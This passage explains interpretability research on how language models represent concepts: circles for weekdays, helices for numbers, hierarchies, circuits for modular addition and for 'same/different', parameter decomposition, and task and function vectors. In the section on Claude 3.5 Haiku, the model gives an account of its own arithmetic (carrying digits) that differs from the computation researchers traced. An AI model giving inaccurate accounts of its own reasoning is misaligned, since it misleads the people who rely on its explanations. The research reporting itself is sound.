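If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, adding days is a rotation. Each day is one seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. With Monday at angle zero, Friday is at 4/7 of a turn. Adding four days gives 8/7, a full turn plus 1/7, which is Tuesday.

In coordinates, Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43) and Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), so the step from Friday to Tuesday is (1.52, 1.22). If "four days later" were a fixed vector, the same step would take Monday to Friday. But Monday is at (1, 0), and adding the step gives (2.52, 1.22), well outside the circle in a direction halfway between Monday and Tuesday. We met the same problem with opposites. Seven repetitions of "the next day" must return to the starting point, and the only fixed vector that does this is zero.

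To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a network can have the circles without being able to calculate with them. The two larger models also failed on the same kind of sum in plain numbers, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so they don't seem to apply their calendar method to every problem of the same form.

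In the main experiment, the researchers trained a probe that reads a position on the circle from the activation vector at the word "Monday". They then replaced that position with another day's, such as Thursday's, and set everything else in the vector to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole vector from a prompt about Thursday. Changing the position usually worked better than copying the five dimensions in which the vectors varied most. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

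The researchers also tried positions that no day occupies, at many angles and distances from the centre. Mistral 7B's answers followed the angle. In a separate check, "very early on Monday" landed on the Sunday side of Monday and "very late on Monday" on the Tuesday side, so the circle seems to represent time continuously rather than as seven separate labels.

This is good evidence that the models read the day from its position on the circle, but it doesn't show that they then rotate it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits one curve to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays or months, and another to the probabilities the model gives to each possible answer. Distances along the two curves roughly match, so the circle resembles the model's behaviour.

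### Numbers on a helix

Numbers go on forever, so a single circle can't hold them, but their last digits repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters use both facts. They modelled the activation vector for a number a as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

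where C is a matrix that they fitted to the activations. The first entry places the number on a line, and each cosine–sine pair places it on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line together with one circle traces a helix, like the thread of a screw. This one has four circles, so it needs nine entries.

To add 37 and 48 on the circle with period 10, we start at 7/10 of a turn and add 8/10. The total is 15/10, or one full turn plus 5/10, so the last digit is 5. Similarly, 37/100 and 48/100 of a turn add up to 85/100 on the circle with period 100. The circle with period 2 shows whether the answer is odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name that comes from studies of modular addition in small networks.

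They tested the helix by patching, mostly in the model GPT-J. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation vector at that number with the fitted helix for the right one, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. For comparison, they inserted the real activation vector, or only its first nine principal components.

| Problem | Whole vector | Helix | Nine components |
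|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect of the whole vector. A helix that the researchers fitted to shuffled numbers had no such effect, so the result isn't explained by the formula being flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix from the activations hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector. But in the other three rows, the helix does worse than a summary of the same size that assumes no particular shape. GPT-J probably also stores other information about numbers that those problems require.

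Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for a and b to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b there, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. It is still unknown how layers 14 to 18 do this. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these layers use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but couldn't isolate that step. As with the calendar, we know more about how the model represents the inputs than about how it combines them.

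A model could also add numbers along the straight line, but Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that circles are more accurate, just as adding with digits is more accurate than using a slide rule. A small error on a line from 0 to 198 can easily change the last digit, whereas neighbouring digits on the circle with period 10 are far apart. Their evidence that GPT-J's line would be too noisy for reliable addition is preliminary.

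### Why the curves bend

Most plots of the day and month circles look flat because they show only two dimensions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the Mistral 7B circles in three dimensions and found that they rise and fall in the third. The years in GPT-2 also follow a winding curve. Such curves are feature manifolds, in which each point represents one value of the feature. Why would a network use extra dimensions for a shape that fits into one or two?

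Modell and colleagues suggest that networks bend representations because this lets the next layer compute more with linear operations. Suppose a network stores temperature t on a straight line, from 0 for freezing to 1 for boiling. A linear probe computes a multiple of t plus a constant, which only rises or only falls as t increases, so it can't pick out lukewarm water. If the network stores the curve (t, t²) instead, a linear probe can compute t − t², which is 0 at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. Adding t³ and higher powers lets a linear probe compute more functions of temperature, but each power takes about one more dimension. Modell and colleagues offer this as a working hypothesis, based on what would be useful to a network.

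When a curve bends, the straight line between two far-apart values cuts across the bends, so its length may be a poor measure of how different the values are. Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as the number of days between two dates. They prove that if cosine similarity between representations falls as this distance grows, for values that are close together, then lengths measured along the curve are proportional to the distances between the values, however much the curve bends.

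In GPT-2, the years lay along the curve in almost perfect order (a rank correlation above 0.99), but recent years were further apart. The spacing fitted very well (a correlation of 0.99) once the researchers measured each year by the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910.

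They chose this scale after the obvious one failed, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For dates and colours, they used vectors from an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into single vectors. The yearly cycle fitted well and the colour wheel only weakly, and they had to discard all but a few dimensions to get either fit. They say the discarded dimensions often showed clear structure too, so a neat circle may be one view of a more complicated shape.

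### Kinds of kinds

A dog is a kind of mammal and a mammal is a kind of animal, so a network has to store these categories as a tree rather than a sequence. Park et al., whose polytopes came up earlier, propose that each step down the tree adds a vector perpendicular to the one for the broader category. If "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" might be (1, 1, 0) and "bird" (1, 0, 1). The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is then (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal", so adding it doesn't change how strongly the vector represents "animal".

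Right angles are weak evidence here too, since random vectors pass the same test. Park et al. responded by showing that, for real categories, the difference between "mammal" and "animal" is nearly perpendicular to "animal", but that this no longer holds when a random vector r replaces "animal". Lee and colleagues point out that this contrast is close to automatic. A random r is nearly perpendicular to "mammal", so (mammal − r)·r is about −r·r, which is never zero. The comparison therefore rules out only that "animal" is unrelated to "mammal", and doesn't establish that the network has organised a whole tree in this way.

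Park et al. also studied only the output vectors of single tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied activations inside the network and included names that span several tokens. They used five trees, covering places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, with chains such as Cairo, Egypt, Northern Africa, Africa. For each level of each tree, they estimated a linear map from an item's activation vector to its parent's. They then ran the map backwards to get a vector for each parent, such as "part of Asia".

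They tested these vectors on held-out branches of the tree. For places, they estimated the map from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correct parent's vector matched the item best in 52% of cases for research topics and up to 93% for organisations. The researchers also intervened on the activations, for instance by subtracting "part of France" at "Paris" and adding "part of Germany". This made the new parent more probable than the old one in 35% of cases for research topics and 57% to 67% for the other trees. Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models tested, responded much less to such changes.

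Transfer between domains matters more for abstract concepts. A map that Sakata and colleagues estimated on one tree often still identified the right parents in another, but the interventions mostly failed, and for some pairs of trees they almost never worked. The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 of the models' several thousand dimensions, and maps for different trees relied on different dimensions. So the model doesn't seem to use one direction, or even one shared subspace, for "is a kind of" everywhere.

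The trees did have similar shapes, however. Sakata and colleagues compared the clouds of parent vectors with a technique that measures features such as clusters and holes without matching points between clouds. The average distance between two trees was 1.88, against 4.87 between a tree and a set of nouns from ordinary text. This looks more like the mapping account, in which domains lie in different places but have the same arrangement. Some of the gap may come from the method, though, because the researchers took the nouns' vectors directly from the model but obtained the parents' vectors through the estimated maps. Similar overall shapes also don't establish which item in one tree corresponds to which item in another.

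### Does this refute the vector account?

The circles and helices contradict the claim that every feature is a single direction. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 definition behind that claim, replied to an early version of the work by Engels and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the definition had run together two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Only the second really mattered to him, and he broke it into two conditions:

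- **Composition as addition:** when several features are present, their vectors add.
- **Intensity as scaling:** when a feature is present more strongly, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction.

A circle can represent the days of the week, with the angle encoding the day and the distance from the origin encoding how strongly that day is present. Each day then has its own direction, so "Friday" lies along a single ray from the origin. The day feature in GPT-2 fits this description fairly well, because its main dimension tracks intensity and the figure looks more like a cone than a flat ring. Linear probes and steering vectors are still justified, since a researcher who cares only about Friday can work with Friday's ray.

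Engels and colleagues accept this. In the published version of their paper, they call their circles linear in the sense that each lies within a small subspace, and nonlinear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension. The number helix and the bent curves of Modell and colleagues also fit Olah's definition, provided that other features add to them without much interference. Olah wasn't confident that the definition would last, but because of it, much of this dispute is now about terminology.

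Under this definition, a longer vector means that temperature figures more strongly in the text, so it can't also mean that something is hotter. Vectors for different temperatures have to differ in angle, which takes at least two dimensions. For example, icy water might be at (1, 0), lukewarm water at (1, 0.5) and boiling water at (1, 1). A linear probe can read the temperature from the second coordinate. But a faint mention of boiling water, at half strength, lies at (0.5, 0.5) and gives the same reading as a clear mention of lukewarm water. Measuring temperature along a single "warmer" direction would therefore mix up heat with emphasis, as Beckmann and Queloz warned.

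One finding does break Olah's conditions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to memorise and repeat a sequence. Recurrent networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 dimensions, distinguished the positions in the sequence by the size of a vector, not its direction. The researchers compare the result to the layers of an onion.

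A simplified version with two tokens, A = 0 and B = 1, shows why linear probes fail here. Suppose the network multiplies the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01, then adds the results. The sequence A, B, B becomes 0.11. The third token is B at 0.01, 0.11, 1.01 and 1.11, and A at 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. In numerical order, the A and B values alternate, so no single threshold separates them. The vectors still add, but making one ten times longer changes which position in the sequence it refers to, when it should only make the token more strongly present.

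This counts against the strong version of the hypothesis even under Olah's reading of "linear". It is unclear how far the result generalizes, because these were small networks on an artificial task, and those with 128 or more dimensions gave each position its own linear subspace. The lack of similar reports from language models does not prove that they have no such codes, since most intervention studies test only linear representations.

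Olah's reply also doesn't solve the harder problem of abstraction. It allows places and organisms to have separate linear subspaces, but then no common direction explains how the model recognises "is a kind of" in both. The reply doesn't cover operations either. "Friday" and "four" can each have a vector that adds and scales as it should, but adding the two vectors doesn't give "Tuesday". To rotate one by the other, a network needs some piece of computation that multiplies coordinates from the two words.

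## The subcircuit account: a concept as a piece of computation

On the subcircuit account, a concept such as "four days later" is in the piece of computation that combines the day with the number. But "in the computation" can have two different meanings.

The weak claim is that a circuit computes a concept and writes the result into the residual stream as a vector. For "warmer than", the circuit might write a vector that means "the first one is warmer". Supporters of the vector account can accept this, since every activation vector comes from some computation, but they would have to admit that the vector is only part of the explanation.

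The strong claim is that the concept exists only in how the network processes things. The comparison routine would still work for drinks, stars and climates, but no vector at any layer would stand for "warmer", so even the best probe for the concept would find nothing. If many concepts were like this, even a complete catalogue of a model's features would leave them out.

### A chess program that moves its queen too early

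The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic example of knowledge that a system has without storing it explicitly. A chess programmer had told him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program was equivalent to that statement. Dennett called this tacit representation, meaning that the system is disposed to behave in a certain way without a stored rule or symbol for that behavior.

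Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, pointed out that the chess example might be less interesting than it looks, because the program could construct the goal "bring out the queen" while it runs, even though its code never mentions this goal. This would happen if the program had a rule to bring out its highest-rated piece under certain conditions, and those conditions usually arose early in the game. The same could happen in a neural network, so a researcher who finds nothing about queens in the weights, or in the activations at one layer, may have looked in the wrong place.

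If the program never constructs such a goal, the information could still be in the system in several ways. Cummins describes three:

- **In the order of the steps.** A program that diagnoses electrical faults checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Once it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, though it may not have recorded this anywhere. Similarly, a chess program might consider its queen only when no other piece has a good move. If its scoring rule favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it will reach the queen too soon.
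- **In the surroundings.** "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon" can lead someone to a house without saying where the house is. The chess program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit in a way that forces the queen out.
- **In an instruction that the system executes.** The program might contain the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and simply obey it. Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which obeys the rule "if pulled, stretch" without representing it.

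Cummins argues that executing a rule is different from believing it. A belief can serve as a premise in other reasoning, and evidence can count against it, but neither is true of an instruction the system merely carries out.

Only the third case looks much like a subcircuit. In the first two, no single part of the program causes the early queen moves. Tacit representation therefore covers more cases than the strong claim, which requires an identifiable mechanism. A language model might have a habit that results from its whole design, or from how people talk to it, in which case neither a vector nor a subcircuit would represent the concept.

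### Smith's argument for tacit representation

Smith used Dennett's idea against the strong feature hypothesis, on which all or nearly all of a network's features are directions. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a system looks up a stored rule about how knights move, something still has to apply the rule. This can't be a further stored rule every time, or the chain would never end.
2. So at some point, the system must apply what it knows through computation that has no stored statement behind it.
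3. The strong feature hypothesis, together with the assumption that each direction has one understandable meaning, implies that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.
4. So these assumptions can't both be true.

Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it selects one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep. Some variable has to record the selected move, but the reasons for selecting it may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith suggests that researchers may be wrong to look for features before circuits, because circuits might be primary and features a by-product they sometimes produce.

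The first two premises are hard to deny, but they show only that *some* knowledge is tacit. Knowledge of how to apply a rule might be tacit even if truth and warmth each have a vector. AlphaZero's search is also ordinary program code that calls the network many times, so the network didn't learn it. Smith used the example only to prove that tacit representation is possible, and said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in the weights of a language model. A supporter of the vector account could also reject the third premise and say that a network computes *with* directions, which leaves open how it computes.

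In the discussion of Smith's essay, one reader thought that existing methods might be unable to distinguish a network that has no direction for a concept from one whose directions people can't interpret. Another asked whether any experiment could do so, even in principle. Smith replied that it would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if someone found a structure that clearly played a role in the network's algorithm but didn't fit the description in terms of directions.

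The same reader then asked whether ordinary feed-forward layers already qualify, since they are nonlinear. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation, but added that in the superposition picture, these layers carry out approximate operations on directions, and everything else is noise. So both sides can find support for their view in the same layer.

For any particular concept, the strong claim would need evidence of three things:

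- The concept governs the network's behaviour, even on unfamiliar material where shortcuts fail.
- A limited set of components is responsible for this behaviour across different subjects, so that ablating them breaks it everywhere and does little other damage.
- No vector carries the concept at any layer or position.

The last condition is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that something is absent. A probe may fail because it tested for the wrong concept, as in the earlier example of black and white stones in Othello.

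There is also a general reason to doubt the strong claim for many concepts. A model's weights are the same for every input, so if it can say which of two drinks is warmer and also which is colder, its activations must differ between the two runs. Something in those activations must determine whether the comparison routine picks the warmer or the colder drink, though it needn't be the same vector for every subject. The strong claim is therefore more plausible for concepts that the network applies all the time, whether or not the text mentions them, than for concepts that a user can ask for by name.

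### Modular addition, step by step

The best-understood circuit for an operation comes from a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to do modular addition. Given two numbers below 113, it had to find the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 50 and 80, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. Sharkey and colleagues note that the network learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. People might instead use ordinary addition and carrying.

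Like GPT-J, the network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a lies at ka/113 of a full turn. With k = 14, the calculation goes as follows:

1. **Turn the inputs into angles.** For 50, 14 × 50/113 is six full turns plus 22/113 of a turn, or 70.1 degrees. Its cosine and sine are (0.34, 0.94). For 80, the angle is −31.9 degrees and the pair is (0.85, −0.53).
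2. **Multiply.** Attention brings both pairs to the last position. The product of the two cosines is 0.29 and the product of the two sines is −0.50. The two mixed products are 0.94 × 0.85 = 0.80 and 0.34 × (−0.53) = −0.18.
3. **Combine the products.** The cosine of the summed angle is 0.29 − (−0.50) = 0.79, and its sine is 0.80 + (−0.18) = 0.62. This is the point at 38.2 degrees.
4. **Score every possible answer.** For each candidate c, the network multiplies 0.79 by the cosine of c's angle and 0.62 by its sine, then adds the results. The total is the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The number 17 also lies at 38.2 degrees, so it scores 1. The number 18 scores 0.71.

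One circle isn't enough to single out 17, because 25 scores 0.998. It is eight steps beyond 17, and eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost exactly one full turn. On a circle with k = 35, 25 scores −0.99 and 17 again scores 1. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 17 a total of 2 and 25 a total of about 0.01. With around five frequencies, only the right answer gets a high total.

The circuit computes the sum and writes it as a point on each circle, as the weak claim says. No vector in this network needs to represent the concept of addition itself, because the network adds whatever it receives and never has to mark a problem as one that calls for addition. In Cummins's terms, it executes the rule without representing it. The strong claim requires that no vector represent the concept, but this network meets that requirement easily because it has only one task. It also can't satisfy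 the condition about different subjects, since it handles only one.

### Which part does the multiplying?

The second step requires multiplying sines and cosines, but neither the weighted sums in a feed-forward layer nor its ReLU multiplies two inputs together. Lawrence Chan, who worked on the original study, recalls that the team checked the layer on every possible input and found that it was well described as doing this multiplication, but they did not explain how it does so.

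After studying other small networks, Chan proposed that the layer uses the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

For 0.34 × 0.85, this gives 0.354 − 0.065 = 0.289. Neurons can't square numbers exactly, but several together can approximate the curve with short straight segments. Later still, Chan and others found that the layer was approximating an integral. Roughly, each neuron contributes the value of a trigonometric function at one point, and the weighted sum of these values is close to the integral, which has the right value.

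So researchers knew what the layer computes well before they knew how, even though the network was tiny and they had chosen its task. As far as Chan knows, the only features we can definitively call a network's true computational units come from toy models trained on such tasks. He also doubts that every network has one clean algorithm to find.

Chan gives the example of a network that sorts pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. We could say that it computes two features, colour and shape, or that it recognises four kinds of object. We could also list its answer to each picture in a small test set. All three descriptions can be accurate for the pictures we tested, and Chan thinks each has its uses, but they can lead to different predictions about new pictures. So what counts as "the circuit for warmer than" may depend on how finely we describe the network.

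### Addition and opposites in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. They approximated the model's feed-forward layers with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others, then tested parts of the graph by intervening on the model itself.

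For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer. The other has a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, which indicates that the answer ends in 5. Together, the paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1, which differs from the computation in the graph.

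The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect has to add 36 to 1959. This is good evidence that the model reuses a piece of computation across subjects. But the feature covers only one entry in an addition table, so the model's ability to add seems to be spread over many such entries and the estimate of size, rather than contained in one compact routine.

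The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. All three graphs shared features for opposites and for smallness, while other features tracked the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave each language's word for "cold". The shared features had stronger direct effects on English words. Larger models also seem to share more between languages, since Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features that a smaller model did.

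These results fit the weak claim well. The features for "opposite" are directions, and they affect a process that turns smallness into largeness. But the process runs partly through attention, and the graphs don't show why the attention heads attend where they do, so the step that produces an opposite is largely missing from them. The researchers also said their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

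The study can't test the strong claim because every node in its graph is a direction, and such a graph can't represent a concept that has no direction. Sharkey and colleagues object that methods of this kind describe the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves.

### How a model computes "same" and "different"

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) focus on attention heads in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B sequences of three arbitrary tokens that followed one of two rules. Under the rule ABA, the third token repeats the first, as in "lamp, river, lamp". Under ABB, it repeats the second. After two complete examples, the model saw the first two tokens of another and had to supply the third. It was right 95% of the time. Because the tokens were random, it couldn't succeed just by knowing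 which words tend to go together.

The researchers propose that three kinds of head do the work:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare each token with the others in its example. What they write depends mainly on which earlier position matched and much less on the token itself, so it acts as a symbol for the role A or B.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, use these symbols to predict which role comes next.
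- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, look up the token that has this role in the unfinished example and output it.

The researchers tested this by patching between prompts in which the same token had different roles. "Lamp" is an A in "lamp, river, lamp" and a B in "river, lamp, lamp", though it comes last in both. Patching early heads at that position pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give, which wouldn't happen if the patched activations carried only the identity of the last token. Ablating the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead ablated the heads in the same layers with the smallest effects, they had to ablate almost all of them to get a similar reduction.

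Here a computation implements the relation "same as". An attention head compares two tokens by taking the dot product of two vectors, and a match produces a large attention weight. The head then writes a vector for the role. So the comparison needs no vector for "same", but its result does have a vector, which again supports the weak claim.

The symbols weren't completely abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why the subject matter of a problem affects how well language models reason about it. They also found that the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors. The causal tests used only small sets of prompts, one model and one simple task.

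In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on a similar task to find out when such symbols develop. They averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA examples to get a vector for role A, and over many ABB examples to get one for role B. They subtracted one vector and added the other at every layer, and counted how often the model switched to the opposite rule's answer. With enough varied training data, the model switched almost every time.

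Some models got the right answers without such a vector. In one experiment, Li and Webb made some tokens appear only in role A during training and others only in role B. The models did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, however many tokens Li and Webb restricted in this way. But the swap worked in 98% of cases when no tokens were restricted and almost never when all of them were. Models trained with a small vocabulary and fully restricted tokens also failed when the researchers reversed the roles at test time, apparently because they had learned which tokens go in which role instead of learning the rule.

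This is why the strong claim has to require behaviour that continues on unfamiliar material. A researcher who tested only familiar examples would have found accurate answers and no vector for the role, and might have concluded that the network had the concept tacitly, when it didn't have the concept at all. The swap is also a limited test, because it can only find a role that has roughly the same vector in every example.

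The circuits varied more than the abstract roles did. Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in their transformers too, but not the two later kinds of head. The network kept the two query tokens in separate subspaces and rotated them when the rule required it, so that the right token ended up where the output layer reads. Networks without any attention also passed the swap test. If quite different circuits can implement the same concept, it is hard to identify the concept with any one of them. A defender of the subcircuit account could say that a concept is a *type* of computation, which different parts can carry out, but would then have to explain what makes two circuits' computations the same type.

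### Looking for concepts in the weights

The experiments so far start from activations or from whole attention heads. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. Activations may also have no single correct breakdown. Suppose a model stores a thousand animals as mixtures of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. One circuit might read the "rabbit" direction to recall a fact about rabbits, while another reads the "furry" direction to predict an allergy. The model uses both directions, but a list of animals and a list of attributes each account for the whole activation vector, so adding them together would count it twice. If we start from the circuits, we can see which directions each one reads.

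Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into parts that each do one small job. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) recovered known mechanisms from toy models this way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

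The method splits each table of weights into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the incoming vector extends along one direction and outputs a proportional amount of a second direction. For example, a piece might read the first coordinate and write twice that amount into the second, turning (3, 5) into (0, 6). The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any given input. Ablating the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the output. To enforce this, the training procedure searches for the combinations of ablations that change the output most.

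The decomposition produced about 10,000 pieces in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. With only the important pieces active, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. This leaves much of the model's ability unexplained, and a more thorough search still found combinations that destroyed its output.

In one test, given "The princess lost", the model assigned "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. Six pieces were enough to produce this answer. Four of them carried the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two responded to "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow. The same six also worked for "The lady lost". With only these six intact, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

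This small gender circuit failed a stricter test. When the researchers removed the other pieces in the most harmful combination they could find, instead of all at once, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A circuit that passed this test had 150 pieces. The original six could produce "her", but they couldn't suppress the other parts of the network that would have predicted something else. Many published circuits were tested by removing all the other pieces at once, so they may be far from complete.

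In the model's circuit for closing brackets, some of the 158 pieces respond only to angle brackets, while others respond to opening brackets of many kinds. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. When the researchers ablated the pieces that write the output of third-layer attention at "v", that probability fell to 0.02. The model still predicted a closing bracket, but it gave other kinds a higher probability than before, and the probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. So the network can still represent that a bracket needs closing when it no longer represents which kind.

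Most pieces in the attention layers span several heads, which complicates Yang and colleagues' account, in which each head has one role. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, as a proof of concept. But every piece reads along one direction and writes along another, so this method also builds some of the vector account into its results. A concept without a vector would have to appear in the interactions among many pieces, which are harder to see.

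One result comes close to such a case. For "The prince lost", Bushnaq and colleagues found another set of six pieces that was enough to produce "his". The pieces that carried information from "prince" were active more often in male contexts but weren't specific to them. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only these six pieces, the model answered "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it.

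If so, the model could treat the prince as male without a vector representing this, just as the fault-finding program needs no record that the power supply is fine once it has reached the capacitors. The evidence is weak, since six pieces again leave out most of the computation. A supporter of the vector account could also reply that the absence of a "female" vector is a value of zero on a gender direction. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that no later part of the network uses that direction to produce "his".

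## Relations and tasks: when a vector starts a procedure

A model can represent a prince as male without involving a second item, but a relation such as "capital of" has to take one item and return another. This makes relations the hardest case for a clean choice between vectors and circuits. A vector is only a list of numbers, so something else has to turn "France" into "Paris". A circuit isn't enough either, because something in the activations must determine which relation the model applies, as with "warmer" and "colder".

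The best evidence for such a state comes from prompts that show a relation without naming it. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a large model will usually answer "dirty". This is in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. In 2023, two groups independently found that they could extract a vector from such a prompt and use it to make the model do the task without any examples.

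### Extracting a task from examples

The simpler method comes from Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. For the task of naming a food's colour, it works like this:

1. Give the model some examples and an unrelated query, such as "apple → red, lime → green, plum →".
2. Save the activation vector at the last arrow, at a layer partway through the network. This is the task vector.
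3. Run the model on "corn →" with no examples, and replace the activation vector at the arrow with the task vector, at the same layer.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. If the vector carries the task, the model should answer "yellow".

Using plum in the first step ensures that the vector can't already contain the answer for corn. Across 18 tasks and several models, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached when given the examples. Without the task vector, the figure was 10–20%.

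Hendel and colleagues also inserted a task vector into prompts whose examples showed a different task. When the prompt's examples showed picking the last item of a list and the vector came from examples of picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. So the later layers seem to rely mostly on the vector, even when they have access to the examples.

The other group looked for the components that produce such a vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, proceeded as follows:

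1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and average the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show any relation. Run the model on these prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, they kept 10 heads out of 448.
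4. Add up the average outputs of these heads on the antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
5. Add this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The selected heads are the same for every task, but their outputs differ. The table shows the average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, French translations, past tenses and plurals.

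| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model could answer correctly after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. Success rates also varied widely around the average. Without examples, the vector for capital cities worked 83.2% of the time and the one for past tenses only 19.7%.

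The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym in 2.4% of cases without the antonym vector and in 52.7% with it, even though the sentence calls for a synonym.

Later papers tried to determine what these vectors are. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed only if using it works about as well as giving the model the examples, and better than a prompt without them. The past-tense vector would hardly meet that standard. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, it may be closer to a blended example than to a name for the task, and later layers would still have to compute the relation from it.

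### More than a step between words

We saw that no fixed step can turn "hot" into "cold" and also "cold" into "hot". Yet a single antonym vector makes the model answer correctly in both directions. Todd and colleagues conclude that the function vector triggers a computation that finds the opposite, rather than being the step from a word to its opposite.

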